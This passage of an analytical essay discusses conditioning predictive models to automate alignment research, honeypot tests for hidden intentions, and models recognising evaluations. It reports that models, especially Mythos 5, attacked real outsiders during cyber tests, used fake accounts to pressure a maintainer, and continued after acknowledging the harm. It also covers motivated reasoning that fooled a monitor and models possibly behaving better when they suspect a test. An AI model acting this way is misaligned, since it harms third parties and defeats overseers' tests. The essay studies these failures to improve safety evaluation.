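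Jermyn accepted this, and both concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising altogether.

The reply rebuts the lottery argument but doesn't answer the original objection. An AI that doesn't know how people elsewhere think will sometimes fake the wrong evidence, whether or not those people draw lots. Hubinger and colleagues later conceded that perfect faking is clearly not fully realistic and that any shortfall helps the user. Nobody has measured f or m, though, so the percentages in the table illustrate the argument and are not estimates of the danger.

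Hubinger and colleagues also describe two problems that don't depend on an improbable condition. A prediction can come true because people act on it, as when a forecast that shares will fall leads investors to sell. A model that accounts for this might favour predictions that make the world easier to predict, which may not be good for people. Their best solution is again to condition on a world without powerful AI.

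The other problem is that the model may assign some probability to its training data coming from a simulation run by a future AI, which could then decide what happens next. Any evidence in a prompt could also appear in such a simulation, so they doubt that conditioning can solve this problem and expect the solution to require tools for inspecting what a model has learned.

### Fiction, imitation and prompts that look like prompts

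The model may first fail in a more ordinary way. As with the newspaper from 2050, it may write what present-day authors imagine such a text would contain, and those authors don't know the solution either.

Hubinger and colleagues share the suspicion but do not consider it fatal, since developers could train on documents in date order or use the source tags. Invented web addresses helped Gao and colleagues' models, which mildly supports using tags. But an address for a fact quiz calls up a kind of text that already exists in large amounts, while a date in 2050 does not.

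They also see an advantage in a model that predicts only the present, because the present contains fewer dangerous AIs to imitate than the future might. But the present contains no solution to alignment, so a condition that assumes one is more improbable, and simulation risk grows.

The model might also treat the documents as a prompt. Documents about a 2,000-year ban are far more likely to be a prompt for a language model than a record of real events, and the training data contain many such prompts. An accurate predictor could then continue by writing more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this for commercial reasons, since a model that merely extends its instructions is of little use. Developers have largely done so by training models to respond to requests, though it is disputed whether such models still predict what a human would have written.

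### Whether it helps only those who are nearly there

Conditioning on a world where researchers solve a safety problem is riskier the less likely they are to solve it in reality. With the same prior of 0.001 and perfect faking, the probability that a malign AI produced the solution is 3% if people would solve the problem in one future out of 32, and 99.9% if they would solve it in one out of a million. When a solution is that unlikely, even the harmless explanations for it are strange, and few of them involve researchers working in peace for decades. The method is therefore safest for people who are already close to a solution.

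Hubinger and colleagues raise much the same worry, that their own proposal seems to work only if things were going to turn out well anyway. Part of their answer is that the predicted researchers have an easier task than real ones, because they only have to write the solution down. Users can also choose conditions that improve the research without being very improbable.

The most modest example is a model that predicts one researcher who is well rested and in a good mood. People work much better on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of good days could be valuable for planning experiments or criticising arguments. Each good day is quite likely by itself, so the condition is far from the dangerous end of the table. But this approach speeds up work that people already know how to do, and wouldn't produce anything close to a finished textbook.

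The objection is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size. Success in one future in 32 is not close to success by most standards, but in the simple model conditioning still gives a 97% chance of a human author. The objection does hold for problems that people would almost never solve.

### Whether trained assistants still predict

The proposal needs a model that predicts. Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that training on human feedback leaves a predictor in place and only fixes a condition, such as "a helpful assistant wrote this". They considered it plausible but uncertain, for two reasons:

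- A base model needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people who plan. Training could turn that machinery to the model's own use and discard the rest.
- The condition that earns high rewards may be complicated. An agent with a simple goal of its own, which works out during training what its developers want to see, could be easier for training to find.

If the hypothesis is false, changing the condition gives no assurance of safety, because an agent can pursue its goal under any prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, or penalizing the model for straying from its starting point. Ideally, this penalty makes reward training a form of conditioning. Real training only approximates that ideal. Dierking and colleagues measured a loss of steerability, which is one sign of the difference.

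More recent statements, including Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant character, partly support the defenders. Hubinger, lead author of the 2023 report, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training on pure prediction has continued to produce predictors even as models have grown much larger. He lowered his estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from this stage of training alone from 5–10% to 1–5%.

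He worries more about later training that rewards models for results on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. In early 2024, he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%, because these tasks favour agents that gather resources and power. He still considers this the most serious threat, although he thinks the relatively small amount of reward training so far has mostly drawn out characters the base model could already play.

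Another form of simulation risk remains in his argument. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so reward training selects other characters. As the model becomes more capable, its imitation of a superintelligence starts to earn higher rewards, and that character might be misaligned and good at hiding it. This can happen without anyone asking for an improbable textbook, because the training itself favours outputs that only a very capable author could produce.

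### The turn to automated researchers

Developers now mostly try to automate safety research by other means. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes such automation as the main plan of many AI companies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the target as AI that matches or exceeds top human experts, which would achieve at least as much as human labour alone, and much faster. In a 2025 essay, Hubinger calls handing the work to an automated researcher a very good plan. The research priorities he lists include interpretability, oversight and better character training, but not conditioning a predictor on an imagined world.

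Competition is one reason for the change. If conditioning alone requires a larger model than reward training does to be useful for research, developers who use only conditioning have to wait for the larger model, which may be more dangerous. A single careless user could also undo their caution, since trying a reckless prompt takes almost no effort once the model exists. Defenders of conditioning can answer that larger models will be built anyway, and that somebody should understand what they predict.

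*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth's objection to training an automated alignment researcher as "garbage-in, garbage-out". They argue that people who can't solve alignment themselves can't train a model to solve it, because they will reward research that repeats their own mistakes. The year-4000 textbook has the same weakness, because the only evidence in the prompt that it is right is that people said so.

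Unlike a predicted author, an agent that works in the present can run experiments and report results that others can repeat. This is a clear advantage, because they can then judge at least some of its work without knowing who or what the model was imitating.

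## Safety tests that depend on the model accepting an invented situation

Jermyn's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models*, the source of the year-4000 textbook example, also proposes a test for hidden bad intentions. A prompt has a language model play Alice, an alignment researcher who does well on a set of research tasks. Her answers could come from an honest researcher, or from an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips and pretends to be honest until it can. To tell them apart, Jermyn would add an opportunity that only the AI would take.

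In the first version, humanity has promised to hand its military hardware and factories to any AI that passes a certain benchmark, even though this would greatly harm people. Alice would gain by coming forward if she were misaligned, but would not want to if she were aligned. The tester then asks the model what people in that world observe and checks whether Alice has taken over. Jermyn calls such prompts honeypots.

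Nobody has made this promise, so the condition is counterfactual, and the test works only if Alice acts as though it were true. If she suspects a trap, she can decline the offer and look aligned. Many current safety tests have the same weakness. They put a model in an invented workplace or a simulated computer network and treat its behavior as evidence of what it would do in a real one. But the tester controls only what the model observes, and the model may infer that the scene is a test.

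Jermyn expected the unconditional surrender to look suspicious, so in a second version the leaders of one country offer to cooperate with an AI if it helps destroy another country. The prompt gives no reason for the war because each added detail is another chance for Alice to notice something wrong, and the model will fill any gap with whatever is most probable. The last version mentions only opportunities that harm people and benefit the AI, and defines both harm and benefit with long lists joined by "or".

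The misprint arithmetic shows why details matter. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 100 that it is in a test. The story contains three convenient details, such as an absent supervisor, each of which would appear in half of all tests but in only a tenth of real situations. If the details are independent, each multiplies the odds by five. Three of them raise the odds to 125 to 100, a probability of 56%, whereas two would give only 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

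By the same calculation, a detail that is more common in real work than in tests, such as an irrelevant error message, lowers the probability that the situation is a test. It is also harder for a tester to leave details out when the model can open files and visit websites. Jermyn's generative model fills in the rest of Alice's world itself, but a tester has to produce a believable response to everything an agent looks up.

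Even a perfectly believable honeypot would miss an AI that causes harm only gradually, or only after some rare event. Jermyn acknowledged both problems.

### How often models suspect a test

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each challenge named a target that the model was allowed to attack and began with notes on earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated software project. Another AI model invented the responses to the tested model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

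A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in reality, because nothing seems to be at stake. If it suspects instead that someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better. The table includes only the first kind of suspicion, in its strongest form.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason given for stopping short |
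|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
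| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may be too low, because the model reached its text limit before finishing in 153 of its 200 runs.

Suspicion of an alignment test is harder to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. Either it often suspected a test without writing it down, or the idea came up only because of the question. The newer Claude models mentioned the possibility much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's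 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed.

Suppose a model suspects an alignment test in 90% of test runs, and attacks in 1% of those runs and 20% of the others. Its overall attack rate in the test is 2.9%. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real sessions, but attacks at the same rates with and without suspicion, its overall attack rate in real sessions is 19.8%. Testers should therefore report separate attack rates for runs in which the model expressed suspicion and runs in which it didn't. Even then, the second group will include runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

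Models seem less suspicious of more realistic material. When AISI built a simulation from the records of a real incident, models questioned their tool results less often than in the 100 invented challenges. But the simulation was also shorter, so the models had less time to find flaws. GPT-6 Astra still showed so much suspicion that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

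The incident happened while AISI was testing how well models carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". AISI found no resulting harm.

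Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. As the condition, they used the summary that the model writes of its own work during compaction:

1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" with "people".
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. Among other things, these stated that the internet was live, that the maintainer was outside the permitted targets, and that an attack would affect real people.
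4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its actions.
5. They also asked the model direct questions about the maintainer, separately from the continued task.

With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with the full set of clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. With only 25 runs, the true rate of continuing could be a little below 90%, but the clarifications clearly did not have the hoped-for effect.

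An explicit prohibition worked much better. The researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they repeated that the people were real and told the model to undo its earlier actions. The model then continued in only three of 25 runs, though even that is alarming given such a plain instruction.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behavior.

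### Disbelief, neglect or indifference

Mythos 5 may not have accepted the clarifications as true. Disbelief would have been correct in the replay, where the maintainer was simulated. Its answers often described the maintainer as simulated, but for bad reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers, it cited the year 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment, much as Gemini 3 had treated a correct date as fictional.

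However, disbelief does not explain the results very well. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the replays, and its direct answers mostly accepted that the harm would be real. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. Yet an AI judge found that what the model had observed since the summary counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a link in only one. The model's stated belief seems to have been a result of its conduct at least as much as a cause of it.

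Alternatively, the model may have understood the clarifications but not used them while working, just as GPT-4 understood that a drawing was upside down but did not turn the penguin. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The edited summary also still listed the attack among the next steps. Text that describes a harmful plan and lists it as a next step is most likely to continue with the plan, just as faulty code tends to be followed by more faulty code. The summary may therefore have strongly favored an attack despite the added facts.

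The third explanation, that Mythos 5 believed the clarifications and put the task first, is also incomplete. One of the 16 clarifications stated that the attack would not lead to the hidden data, so a model that believed all of them and cared only about the task had no reason to continue. Mythos 5's response to the prohibition proves that it could read its notes and act on them, but not that it believed the maintainer was real, since a model that thought he was simulated might obey a ban just as readily.

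Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation that combines these elements: motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models. They suspect that training rewards this habit, but admit that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which investigates four other incidents, reports examples of biased reasoning during reward training. It found no increase as training went on and identified no single cause.

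The word "motivated" is perhaps stronger than the data require, but the pattern changes what a tester can infer from a model's statements. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Similarly, one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

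Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because models also say this in real situations. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and several models made them while attacking real systems. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model has recognised that it is in an alignment test.

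### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results if the tester changes one thing at a time. The table gives the expected effect on the attack rate.

| Change | The model disbelieved the statement | It did not use the statement | It believed it and attacked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the statement just before the harmful step | Little change | Fewer attacks | Little change |
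| Let the model verify that the target is real | Fewer attacks | Little change | Little change |
| Write into its reasoning that the target is real | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks | Little change |

The forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* proposes the last of these, along with adjusting the model's internal state so that it treats the situation as real. It also suggests testing earlier versions of the model, with less post-training, to see whether they assume they are in a simulation as readily. It cautions that there is no reliable science for determining what a model believes.

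Anthropic has tried something close to the second comparison. In one of its incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library after being wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic replayed the run from various points with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop, which suggests that disbelief played some part in that case. But other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was therefore sufficient, and something about being in the middle of the task changed how the model interpreted it.

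Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked significantly less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Permission was the decisive condition for this model, and a test that varied only whether the target was real would have missed its effect.

AISI's 16 clarifications mixed statements about reality, permission and usefulness. A cleaner test would vary the first two separately, describing the target as real or simulated and the attack as permitted or forbidden. The tester would run all four combinations, plus a fifth version with a neutral sentence of the same length, in case any change to the notes alters the model's behavior. The test should use a scenario in which the model attacks about half the time. Mythos 5 attacked in every replay without the prohibition, so a clarification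 that somewhat raised or lowered its tendency to attack could have gone unnoticed.
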